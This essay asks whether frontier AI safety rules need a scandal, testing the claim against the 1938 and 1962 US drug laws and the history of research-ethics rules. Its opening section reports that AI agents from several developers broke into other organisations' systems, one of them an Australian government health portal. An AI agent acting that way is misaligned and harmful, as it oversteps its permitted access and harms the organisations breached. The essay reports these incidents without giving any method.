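# Do AI Safety Rules Need a Scandal? What Past Reforms Suggest

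## What does it mean to say that rules need a scandal?

Governments in late 2026 are deciding what duties to place on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The question became urgent after July, when several of these companies began to disclose that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. AI safety rules are duties on a frontier developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, report failures to an authority, submit to an outside audit, or hold back a model that is not safe enough. California and the European Union already require developers to report serious incidents, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) judges that no breakout by an AI agent so far has clearly met the state laws' definition of a reportable incident.

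Washington has responded with voluntary measures. Leading developers signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Some of the companies want more. Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, has suggested mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a government power to block a release, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The article adds that eleven weeks after his first appeal there was still no new law. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford but startups cannot.

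This argument relies on a common reading of history, in which governments regulate after a scandal and seldom before one. The usual examples are medical research and intelligence agencies. A scandal is the public exposure of conduct or harm that many people judge to be wrong. People who say that rules need a scandal may mean any of three things, and evidence against one does not necessarily refute the others.

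### Necessary, sufficient, or only faster

The strongest reading is that reform cannot happen without a scandal. Gardels describes a version of this view in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said on a podcast that the head of one AI company expects no effective government action before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive considers such a disaster the best case, because the alternative is a bigger and perhaps irreversible one later.

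One clear reform that passed without a scandal refutes the strict claim that rules always need one. Anyone who claims only that such reforms are rare has to count how many reforms passed with and without a scandal. Neither claim can be tested if any embarrassing episode from the previous decade can count as the scandal, so defenders of either have to name the event and show that the people who wrote the rule were reacting to it.

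*Warning shots*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, offers nuclear weapons as a counterexample, because governments understood their destructive power before anyone had set one off. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because governments used that understanding to build the bomb, and the disarmament proposals the post mentions came after Hiroshima. The post argues more convincingly that an AI accident could kill legislators too, which gives them a motive they have had for few other safety laws.

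To say that a scandal is sufficient is to say that exposure reliably brings reform. Hardly anyone would defend this claim outright, but people assume it when they hope that a small AI disaster will persuade others for them. A scandal that brings no reform by a set deadline refutes the claim. Without a deadline, reform can always be "still to come". School shootings are evidence against the claim. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) points out that they seize the attention of the public and legislators but do not often change policy. It explains that on bitterly contested issues, rival groups rush in with their own accounts of the problem and crowd each other out. The size of the harm does not settle whether reform follows, either. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) quotes the moderator of an industry panel as saying that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new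 regulation".

In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025), Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI disaster that fails in this way. An AI that runs intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients, but the news comes out one hospital at a time. One report blames a power cut, another a bad firmware update, and by the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has stopped following the story. This thought experiment is not evidence of how often this would happen, but it shows that people have to agree on what happened, a step the sufficiency claim leaves out.

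*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) raises a more formal doubt. It models a race between developers in which a disaster would cost the leader and the follower the same amount. A smaller accident that raises everyone's estimate of that cost raises it equally for both, so the advantage of going first doesn't change. The model covers developers' incentives, not the behaviour of parliaments, and the paper allows that an accident severe enough to make regulators impose liability would change the race.

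The most modest reading is that a scandal speeds up or reshapes a reform already under way. IAPP's *Predicting the Next AI Disaster* (2026), an announcement for a session at a privacy association's conference, takes this view when it says Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance "accelerated" the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The dates are consistent with this, since the European Commission published its draft in January 2012, more than a year before the leaks. If nobody had a draft before the scandal, "accelerated" is too weak a word, because the scandal started the reform. If the draft passed on its old timetable with its old wording, the scandal had no effect. And if the scandal only accelerated a reform that was coming anyway, that reform did not need a scandal.

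### Harm, exposure and reform

A typical case has three dates: when the harm happened, when the public learned of it, and when the rule changed. Popular histories tend to skip the time between them, as if the harm led directly to the law.

The gap between harm and exposure can be long, and the people responsible for the harm often control how long that gap lasts. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian government health portal and, by Fischer and Presta's account, waited a month before telling the government in an email to a general public inbox. When years pass without reform, and reform follows soon after exposure, the harm alone was evidently not enough to move those with the power to act, either because they did not know about it or because nobody was pressing them. Sometimes officials learn of a harm privately and change the rule before the newspapers find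 out. Scandal does not cause such reforms, but they still come only after harm has occurred.

Incident reporting, a duty to tell an authority about failures and near misses within a set time, is meant to shorten this gap, but it did not do so for the public in 2026. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, people learned of the recent AI incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators and the companies that the agents had breached. The paper does not list mandatory reporting among these sources.

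The time between exposure and reform is another kind of evidence about a scandal's role. A serious statute takes more than three weeks to draft, so a law passed very quickly was usually written before the exposure. After ten years, it is doubtful that the scandal led to the reform, because elections, court rulings and other scandals will have happened in between.

### Events that are not quite scandals

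A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or revelation that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. For example, a mayor and commuters might hear about a footbridge collapse from the same radio bulletin. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defined the term precisely, and DeLeo and colleagues, Birkland among them, conclude that COVID-19 does not fit the definition because the pandemic came on slowly and experts had expected something like it. Many scandals are focusing events, but a scandal can also emerge over years, and a focusing event such as a flood can happen without anyone being to blame.

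In AI debates, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger believable. A wall socket that melts a plug is a warning shot if it convinces a family that the wiring could burn the house down, but not if they shrug and buy a new plug. A comment under Elmore's essay quotes the complaint that the term is circular, because people apply it only to events that have already convinced them. The circularity matters when somebody proposes to wait for a warning shot before acting, since there may never be an event that everyone recognises as one. It matters less if belief and reform are kept separate, so that an event can persuade many people and still change no law. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* says reform also requires, among other things, that the event is sudden, that people attribute it to AI, and that a worked-out policy response is ready.

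A capability demonstration shows what a technology can do without itself causing serious harm. For example, a locksmith might open a bank's new vault in front of an audience without taking anything. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was also a capability demonstration. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, which uses a hand-coded list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025, finds that these events rose from 0.15 a month to 1.00 a month after the launch, when press coverage of AI was unusually favourable. The timing alone cannot prove that the launch caused the rise, but the launch does not seem to have been a scandal.

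An anticipatory rule is one that a government adopts before the harm it addresses has occurred on any notable scale, as when a town fences a new reservoir before anyone has drowned in it. California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required risk assessments and a shutdown capability for very large AI models, was an attempt at one. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, describes it as an effort to address severe risks pre-emptively. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

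### The cases nobody remembers

Suppose a town fences off its water before anyone drowns. Ten years later it has had no drowning, inquiry or memorial, and a new resident may reasonably wonder what the fence is for. Nobody writes that town's history, and little is written about a second town, where a child drowned, the newspaper ran the story for a week, and the council did nothing. People remember a third town, where a child drowned and the council then built a fence. Anyone who reasons from memory will conclude that towns build fences because children drown.

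Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they had the outcome one wants to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how it can mislead. Scholars of economic development had noticed that the governments of five fast-growing countries, Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, kept labour unions weak or under control, and had inferred that this helped growth. Geddes scored a wider range of developing countries from 1 to 4 on how far they repressed labour and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. In the full sample it accounted for 7 per cent, and the slope was slightly negative, because slow-growing countries had repressed their unions just as often. She cautioned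 that so simple a test could not disprove the theory, but it did remove the reason people had for believing it.

The same thing can happen with scandals. Suppose a researcher follows 200 industries for twenty years and sorts them by whether each had a scandal and whether each got a reform (the numbers are imaginary).

| | Reform | No reform | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandal | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| No scandal | 16 | 144 | 160 |
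| Total | 28 | 172 | 200 |

In this imaginary world, a scandal is neither necessary nor sufficient for reform, though scandals do seem to matter. Of the 40 scandals, 28 led to no reform, and of the 28 reforms, 16 had no scandal behind them. But reform came to 30 per cent of the industries with a scandal and 10 per cent of those without. Historians write books about the 12 industries in the top left cell, which had both, so someone who read only those books could wrongly conclude that reform always needs a scandal and always follows one.

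If 48 of the 160 quiet industries got a reform instead of 16, the rate there would also be 30 per cent. A scandal would then make no difference to the chance of reform, even though everything in the twelve books would still be correct.

Which cases to examine depends on the claim. Testing whether reform requires a scandal takes only a look at reforms, as long as it covers all of them and not just the famous ones. Testing whether a scandal is enough to produce reform means looking at all the scandals. Learning whether scandals make reform more likely means comparing how often reform happens with and without one. *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) finds this kind of comparison missing from a well-known theory of social revolutions. Foreign threats might make revolution more likely without always producing one, but nobody can tell without the rate of revolution in countries that faced no such threat.

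Even the full table can mislead. Dangerous industries may have more scandals and more reforms even if the scandals don't contribute to the reforms. Good early rules also prevent some scandals, so scandals will be concentrated in unregulated industries. A historian who works backwards from scandals will then nearly always find that rules were missing. Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018), in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, tried to address some of these problems in accounting by assembling a long historical series of scandals.

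### Four questions for a single case

Tables of this kind need many cases, and most kinds of reform have only a handful. The evidence about a single reform has to come from the documents, and answering four questions yields most of what can be learned from them.

1. Was a proposal drafted before the event? Dated bills, committee reports and agency memos answer this. An earlier draft means that the event did not supply the idea. If there was none, the acceleration claim fails for that case.
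2. Who pushed it? Often it is a policy entrepreneur, a person or group with a proposal prepared who pushes it when a policy window opens, that is, in the short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a willing government coincide. If the same people had pushed for years and lost, the event probably changed their chances and not their minds. If the regulated companies took up the cause, Sacks's suspicion about whom the rule serves deserves a look.
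3. What changed in the text afterwards? This means setting the last draft from before the event beside the law. New clauses aimed at the event show that it reshaped the reform, and identical wording suggests that it affected the timing at most. The passage of a law is weak evidence that anyone learned anything, since DeLeo and colleagues observe that many laws after disasters simply send more money to existing programmes.
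4. What would probably have happened without the event? Nobody can observe this, so the answer is always an estimate. The best evidence is how the proposal was faring beforehand, and whether similar places that had no such event adopted the same rule anyway.

The answers can conflict. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. DeLeo and colleagues say the spill overcame a lengthy legislative deadlock. A deadlock implies that legislators were already fighting over proposals, so the spill did not originate the reform. But the deadlock also makes it hard to believe that the Act would have passed in 1990 without the spill.

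## How does a scandal turn into a law?

Congress had deadlocked over oil spills for years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, but it passed a law within seventeen months of the accident. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of how an event can end such a deadlock, based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described policymaking as three streams that flow at the same time and mostly independently.

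The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to think they should act on. Officials learn of these conditions from statistics, complaints about existing programmes and disasters. The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists in agencies, universities and lobby groups write, criticise and rewrite for years, whether or not anybody in power is interested. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, the public mood and the strength of organised interests. A large change becomes likely when somebody joins all three streams while a policy window is open.

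A scandal mostly feeds the problem stream, and a bad enough one also changes the public mood, but it does not produce a bill. The proposal often comes first, and its supporters wait for a problem to attach it to. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention tends to jump to another subject before anyone has worked out a solution, so a proposal that does not exist when the window opens will probably arrive too late. They add that most windows close before anyone has used them. The Commons Library's summary of Kingdon lists some of the reasons: the crisis passes, a key official leaves, people believe that somebody has fixed the problem, or no single alternative emerges. According to the same summary, a new administration or a shift in the national mood can also open a window, so on Kingdon's theory a scandal is only one route to reform.

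### Who is ready, and for how long

Whether anyone uses a window for reform depends a good deal on who was already organised. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated discussion in their field. Some also mobilised interest groups, which often tried to widen the issue or contain it. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) contrasts earthquakes with hurricanes. Seismologists and structural engineers form a community that wants better research and stronger buildings, and they bring proposals to Congress after an earthquake. Hurricanes had no comparable community, and the hearings after them dealt mostly with relief money. In a later paper, Birkland says that an event provides better arguments for people who already wanted a change.

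Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), asked why policy can stay the same for decades and then change abruptly. In quiet periods, they argued, a small group of officials, companies and legislators runs each field. The group stays in power as long as it controls where decisions are made and most outsiders accept its favourable picture of the subject. Opponents defeat it by spreading a more negative picture and by taking the dispute to a different committee, court or level of government. Each success draws in more critics, so the change speeds up. Their best-known example, American nuclear power, shows that a sudden change in policy does not have to start with a disaster. In 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry.

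Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, proposed that public attention to a problem passes through five stages. At first, experts know of the problem but the public ignores it. The public then becomes alarmed and enthusiastic about solving it, realises what the solution would cost, and loses interest. Finally, the problem enters "a twilight realm of lesser attention" (Downs, quoted in Cahn). Downs noted that agencies and programmes created during the enthusiastic stage tend to outlive it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) examined the history of American government organisations and found that they were busiest during the peak of public concern or immediately after it. If that is right, a reformer has until roughly the end of the second stage to act.

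All four theories predict that a scandal will matter most where a group has been waiting with a draft law. American drug law is a good test of this because Congress rewrote it twice in twenty-five years, each time after a drug disaster, and the records are unusually complete.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was mainly a law about labels and purity. David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft its replacement, explains in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the old Act did not prohibit harmful drugs. If a medicine met its own stated strength and carried no false label, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not stop its sale, even if it killed people. False claims of a cure were also hard to punish, because the government had to show fraud. The maker of Banbar, a horsetail weed extract sold for diabetes, was tried under this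 provision and acquitted. The weed itself was harmless, but someone who took Banbar instead of insulin would die. Congress had made only five changes to the Act since 1906, one of which was to delete the words "and Labor" from a cabinet secretary's title.

The campaign to replace the 1906 Act began without a disaster. Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933, and that year a book on unsafe products, *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs*, became a best-seller. Rexford Tugwell, the new assistant secretary of agriculture, asked the head of the FDA whether the Act was adequate. When told it was not, he organised a group to draft a new bill. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the bill on 12 June 1933, and later admitted that he had not read all of it first.

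The bill then spent five years in Congress. Makers of patent medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a mislabelled product in many places at once. Magazine publishers feared for their advertising revenue. The Federal Trade Commission, which already policed advertising, lobbied to keep that job, and on 20 June 1936 the House rejected a compromise on this by 190 votes to 70. Apple growers objected to limits on lead and arsenic residues, and according to Cavers their association had the support of nearly every senator from the apple-growing states. A law barred the FDA from spending money to influence Congress, so its officials assembled an exhibit of dangerous and fraudulent products that the agency could not act against under the 1906 Act. A columnist named it the "Chamber of Horrors". The Senate passed a revised bill in March 1937, but the House ended its session that summer without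 acting on it.

Sulfanilamide was a valuable new treatment for streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely as a tablet and a powder. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that in June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that southern customers wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, an industrial chemical used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was poisonous. Shipments began in early September. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association, and three days later the FDA heard from a New York physician.

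Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the medicine, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. It killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The inspectors could legally seize it only because "elixir" implies an alcoholic solution and this one contained no alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the company would have broken no federal law.

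The pending bill would not necessarily have saved these people. Cavers, who had every reason to say the opposite, thought it quite possible that the disaster would have happened even if Congress had passed any of the earlier versions. Those versions would have given the FDA proper grounds to seize a dangerous drug, but only once it was on sale. Copeland therefore introduced a separate bill in the short session at the end of 1937, and Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky wrote a fuller version, which a House committee added to the main bill.

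Under this new-drug section, a manufacturer had to send the government its safety tests, the drug's composition, its manufacturing methods, samples and proposed labels. It could start selling after 60 days unless the Secretary of Agriculture refused, which he could do if the tests were inadequate or he had too little information to judge. Carpenter (2007), in a draft introduction to *Reputation and Power*, notes that very few government agencies can block a product before it is sold, and considers the difference between this power and the power to act afterwards crucial.

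Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June 1938. Most of it took effect a year later, but the new-drug section applied at once.

The deaths added one section to the bill but left opposition to the rest largely unchanged. In January 1938 the House voted to strengthen the Trade Commission's control over food and drug advertising, and by March the FDA's supporters had lost that fight for good. The apple growers then came close to ruining the bill. In the spring they persuaded a House committee to let any one of more than eighty district courts suspend a regulation nationwide. The Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, replied that he would rather keep the 1906 Act than have the new one with that clause. The House passed the clause anyway on 1 June, more than seven months after the poisonings, and negotiators from the two chambers softened it ten days later.

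### How officials presented the deaths

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) uses the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to examine the "tragedy narrative" of regulation, in which a dramatic event shows what an unregulated market can do, the public is outraged, and elected officials respond. Carpenter and Sin note that this narrative is now commonplace among scholars, and that the events scholars cite have little in common, from Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* to the gas leak at Bhopal. The narrative leaves out the people who decide how the public hears about an event.

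Carpenter returned to the episode in the finished *Reputation and Power* (2010). According to a former FDA employee's review in the magazine Asterisk, Carpenter argues that the agency and its allies in Congress drove the reform by shaping how people understood the crisis. The poisonings received limited news coverage at first. The reviewer writes that most victims were African-American men, whom the press largely ignored, and that public sympathy grew only after a report co-written by the Department of Agriculture highlighted the death of a young white girl.

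Both houses of Congress had asked the Secretary of Agriculture for that report on the deaths. The FDA was part of his department, so officials who had wanted a new law since 1933 helped write the official account of why the country needed one. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, complained in public that he had to proceed on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding" and that only a comprehensive new Act could prevent more deaths. Both statements were fair, but they also shifted the focus from one careless company to a weak law, a problem that called for legislation.

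Skilful presentation was evidently not enough without the right event. In his statement, Campbell reminded reporters that dinitrophenol, a recent drug, had killed and blinded people and was still doing so, and that cinchophen, a painkiller, destroyed the liver. The same officials had worked under the same weak law, with an exhibit of lethal products on display, but neither drug had led Congress to require safety tests before sale. The elixir killed its victims within weeks, and investigators could trace every death to one company's product. That probably made it easier to use as a case for reform than a drug that did its damage slowly, among patients who were already ill.

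There is less evidence of the public outcry in the tragedy narrative. Cavers says the bill never attracted widespread public attention. By his count, the *New York Times* put it on the front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the Act passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask about the bill's progress. Cavers is describing coverage of the bill, and the poisonings may have moved people who had never heard of it. Still, his account suggests the deaths influenced the law mainly through a few officials, legislators and women's organisations who already knew what changes they wanted.

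### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The second rewriting of the drug law began in December 1959, when Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on why medicines cost so much. Witnesses also complained that companies sold drugs that did not work, or worked no better than cheaper ones. Kefauver's 1961 bill would have made companies license their patents to competitors after three years and prove that their drugs were effective. The 1938 Act required proof only of safety. By the early summer of 1962, his opponents in the Senate had severely cut back the bill.

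Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere also gave to pregnant women for nausea. It caused thousands of severe birth defects, and its German maker withdrew it in November 1961. An American company had applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer who had worked on the elixir poisonings as a pharmacologist at the University of Chicago. She found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. Each time she declared the application incomplete, the 60-day period started again. The company withdrew its application in March 1962. Kelsey had relied on the new-drug section of the 1938 law, including its provision that the FDA could refuse an application solely because information was missing.

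That section also had a gap that let experts try drugs the government had not cleared. The company had used this exemption to give more than two million thalidomide tablets to over a thousand American doctors. A small number of affected babies were born in the United States.

For months after the German withdrawal, few Americans took much notice. Then, on 15 July 1962, the *Washington Post* ran Morton Mintz's article about Kelsey, the FDA's "heroine". Kefauver's subcommittee had leaked him the story, and Carpenter, quoted in Asterisk, calls it "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation". President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments unanimously, and Kennedy signed them on 10 October.

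The central provision of the new law had little to do with the scandal. It required what OncoZine's *A Therapeutic Disaster Results in Better Regulation* summarises as substantial evidence of efficacy from adequate and well-controlled clinical studies. Thalidomide would probably have met that standard, because it worked as a sedative. Better trials might have revealed more of its side effects, but trials without pregnant women would not have revealed the birth defects. Other clauses did respond to the scandal. They tightened control over experimental drugs and required the FDA's active approval before a company could sell a drug, whereas previously a company could start selling if the agency had not responded within 60 days. The law left out Kefauver's patent licensing provision, which bore most directly on prices.

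Kingdon's theory fits this case very closely. A senator had a proposal but no crisis. When a crisis came that the proposal did not really address, his staff used a newspaper to link the two.

### Which version of the claim survives

The answers to the four questions for judging a single case differ between these laws. In 1938 the bill existed before the event, but its most important section, safety review before sale, did not. The idea was already available, since Asterisk says that the FDA had wanted the power to approve drugs for some time. But according to Cavers, the drafters of 1933 had to revise the law within its existing framework, in which the FDA mostly acted after a violation. Looking back in 1938, he judged that Congress would not have accepted anything more ambitious, and he doubted that a full licensing system was workable yet. *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's own history,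 lists reforms the agency was seeking when Roosevelt took office. The list includes factory inspections and control of advertising but not safety review before sale. In 1962 the main provision had been on paper for more than a year, and the clauses that came out of the scandal were smaller ones, such as one on patients' consent to experimental drugs that senators added in August.

In both cases, the same people pushed for reform before and after the disaster. In the 1930s they were Copeland, Campbell and the women's organisations, and in 1962 they were Kefauver's staff and their allies at the FDA. The disasters seem to have improved their chances of success more than they changed their opinions.

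It is harder to say what would have happened without the elixir. Cavers writes that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. The industries apparently agreed, since he says they wanted a narrow bill that the public would accept as reform. But he was writing within months of a victory he had worked for and calls himself "a biased judge", and the failures of 1936 and 1937 show that the date was uncertain. Congress would probably still have replaced the 1906 Act, perhaps a year or two later, but without the new-drug section. Britain's experience supports this, though one country is thin evidence. It had no such poisoning in the 1930s, and no official review of new drugs' safety until after thalidomide.

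Without the scandal, some drug bill might well have passed in 1962, but probably one close to the version Kefauver's opponents had already cut down. The scandal restored provisions he was losing.

The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act as a whole did not need a scandal, but its new-drug section, which later kept thalidomide off the US market, may have. Nor was a scandal enough to get the law passed, since dinitrophenol was killing people in public view while the bill sat in committee. The more modest claim that a scandal speeds up or reshapes a reform already under way holds in both cases. The main effect of the Elixir Sulfanilamide scandal was to add a power to the law that five years of earlier bills had not contained.

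## Did research ethics rules come from scandals?

The 1962 drug amendments were the first federal law to require doctors to get people's consent before testing new drugs on them. Histories of research ethics rules usually describe a series of scandals, in which the crimes of Nazi doctors led to a code of ethics, abuses in American hospitals came to light in the 1960s, and the exposure of the Tuskegee syphilis study in 1972 finally made Congress act. David Rothman's *Strangers at the Bedside*, a well-known history of American medical ethics, opens with "Change began with a whistle-blower and a scandal."

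*Bioethics as a Governance Practice* notes doubts about whether the scandal account is accurate for particular rules, and allows that it may be "more myth than history". Laura Stark offers the main alternative in *Behind Closed Doors* (2012), tracing today's ethics committees to one that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, set up in the 1950s without a scandal to prompt it. The dates largely settle the disagreement, favouring the scandal account at some steps and Stark's at others.

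### The Nuremberg Code

In August 1947 an American military court at Nuremberg convicted 16 of the 23 Nazi doctors and officials tried for their part in experiments on prisoners, and sentenced seven to death. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, several of the doctors had argued that nothing in international law separated legal experiments from illegal ones. The judges responded with ten conditions for permissible experiments, beginning with the voluntary consent of the subject. These became known as the Nuremberg Code.

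Much of the Nuremberg Code's wording came from Andrew Ivy, a physiologist the American Medical Association had sent as an expert witness. Moreno (1997), in *Reassessing the Influence of the Nuremberg Code on American Medical Ethics*, recounts that Ivy wrote his rules in August 1946 and that the Association approved a shorter version that December, two days after the trial opened. The judges then declared that scientists already understood these principles, and Moreno wonders why the judges needed to write them down if that was so.

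American practice in the same years did not match the judges' claim. In the 1990s, a presidential committee investigating Cold War radiation experiments found that American doctors had done research on sick patients without their consent and with no prospect of helping them. Its report's chapter *Nuremburg and Research with Patients* contrasts these findings with what witnesses had told the court.

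Few American doctors thought the Code applied to them. Moreno quotes the psychiatrist and law professor Jay Katz, who summed up their view of it as "a good code for barbarians". Moreno explains that Nazi conduct seemed too extreme to have any bearing on ordinary hospitals, that doctors trusted the Hippocratic tradition to keep them honest, and that an absolute rule of consent would have stopped research on children. No government had made the Code law, and it had no means of enforcement, according to MIT Technology Review. One of the worst medical scandals in history therefore changed very little in the United States, even though American judges had responded to it with the Code.

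Parts of the American government did take notice, but in private. In 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission learned that wartime doctors had injected hospital patients with plutonium. Its general manager wrote two letters setting conditions for such research, and the November letter required the patient's "complete and informed consent in writing". Moreno could not show that the trial prompted the letters, but he found that officials worried about lawsuits and bad publicity. The letters did not circulate widely, and in 1951 an information officer at the Los Alamos laboratory had to ask what the policy was.

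In October 1952 a Defense Department lawyer, Stephen Jackson, advised a senior medical council to adopt the Nuremberg Code in full, because it already had international legal standing. The council agreed and added a ban on experiments on prisoners of war. The Secretary of Defense issued the policy in February 1953 as a top-secret memorandum, so most of the doctors it was supposed to govern could not read it.

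Stark told Rubenstein (2012), in *5 Questions With . . . Laura Stark on Human-Subject Regulations*, that in 2002 she took a compulsory ethics course whose manuals credited the Code with starting American research ethics. At the time, she was also reading histories that explained why the Code had so little influence in America.

### A committee at a new hospital

In 1953 the NIH opened a research hospital, the Clinical Center, and some of the people who lived there were healthy. The first of these "normal volunteers" were Brethren and Mennonite men who objected to fighting in Korea and served as experimental subjects instead. Medical ethics had always been based on the idea that a doctor was trying to help the patient, but experiments on healthy men were not meant to help them.

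On 17 November 1953 the NIH issued rules to deal with this, which Frankel (1972) describes in *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects*. A Clinical Research Committee of scientists from the institutes and the hospital reviewed every project that used healthy volunteers. It reviewed a project on patients only if an institute or a director referred it as unusually hazardous or far from accepted practice. The director of the NIH made the final decision on its recommendations. Subjects had to receive an explanation they could understand, but had to sign a consent form only if the hazard was unusual. James Shannon, who directed the NIH from 1955 to 1968, told Frankel that officials had thought it "intrusive" to come between doctors and their patients.

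The Clinical Center had only just opened, so nobody there was reacting to a scandal. This is the strongest evidence for Stark's account, though the committee she describes protected the institution as well as the volunteers. According to a review of her book in *Science*, quoted in Drake (2012), *Stark’s New Book Reviewed in January Issue of Science*, group review began as a way of "protecting research from intrusive regulation", and in particular from a requirement that subjects sign detailed consent forms.

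But the rules covered one hospital, and most NIH-funded research took place in universities. By tradition, NIH grants came with almost no conditions. In the late 1950s officials considered imposing the Nuremberg Code or something similar on grant holders but gave up, largely because they could not devise one code to fit every kind of experiment. In 1960 they paid Boston University to find out what hospitals and medical schools were doing on their own. In 1962, nine years after the NIH had set up its committee, the university's researchers wrote to 86 departments of medicine and received 52 replies. Only nine departments had a written procedure, and only two of those procedures applied to clinical research in general. Sixteen departments used special consent forms.

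### Cancer cells in Brooklyn and the 1966 policy

Shannon was already uneasy. He told Frankel about a university surgeon who, without consulting anyone, had transplanted an animal's kidney into a patient, in an operation unlikely to help the patient or teach doctors anything. The 1962 debate in Congress over experimental drugs had also made NIH officials think harder about what counted as consent. In late 1963 they began serious discussions with the office of the Surgeon General, who headed the NIH's parent agency, the Public Health Service.

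A public scandal followed almost at once. In July 1963 Chester Southam, a cancer researcher at the Sloan-Kettering Institute, had arranged for doctors to inject live cancer cells into 22 patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn to study how the body rejects them. The patients knew the injection was some kind of experiment, but nobody told them it contained cancer cells. A member of the hospital's board went to court to see the records, and by early 1964 the case was in the newspapers. New York's Board of Regents, which licensed doctors, found Southam and the hospital's director of medicine guilty of fraud or deceit and put them on probation for a year. The American Association for Cancer Research later elected Southam its president.

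The Public Health Service had helped to pay for the experiment. When a patient sued, the hospital demanded that the service take over its defence. The service refused, but its officials saw that the service was vulnerable. At a September 1965 meeting of its advisory council, one participant said that if the Southam case came to court the service would "look pretty bad" for having no system that could even alert it to such problems.

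Frankel's evidence suggests that the scandal mostly strengthened people who were already trying to get a policy. Shannon had asked a colleague, Robert Livingston, to study the problem. In its report of November 1964, Livingston's group mentioned the Brooklyn case and warned that more "untoward events" were likely. The group still advised against an NIH code, which might "inhibit, delay, or distort" research, and recommended leaving the matter mainly to the profession. Shannon found that part of the report "wholly unsatisfactory" and took his own proposal to the advisory council, which adopted a version of it in December 1965.

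On 8 February 1966 the Surgeon General, William Stewart, ordered that no institution would receive a Public Health Service grant for research on human beings unless a committee of the investigator's colleagues reviewed the work first. The committee had to consider the subjects' rights and welfare, how the investigator would obtain consent, and the risks and possible benefits. The order did not need a vote in Congress and met little opposition. By 1970 the NIH supplied about 53 per cent of federal money for medical research, so nearly everyone in the field had to go through it.

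The 1966 policy is therefore a mixed case. The officials behind it already had a model, the committee at the Clinical Center, and had been worrying about university research before the Brooklyn story broke. The story gave them a good argument for the policy and made them fear another scandal. Shannon told the council that "keeping the Government out of trouble" was a minor part of the service's responsibility, but he evidently thought it important enough to mention.

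### Beecher's 22 examples

The whistle-blower in Rothman's opening sentence is Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia at Harvard. His paper "Ethics and Clinical Research", published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 16 June 1966, described 22 studies, including the Brooklyn cancer study, that had put people at risk, often without their knowledge. Respectable researchers had done the work, and leading journals had published much of it.

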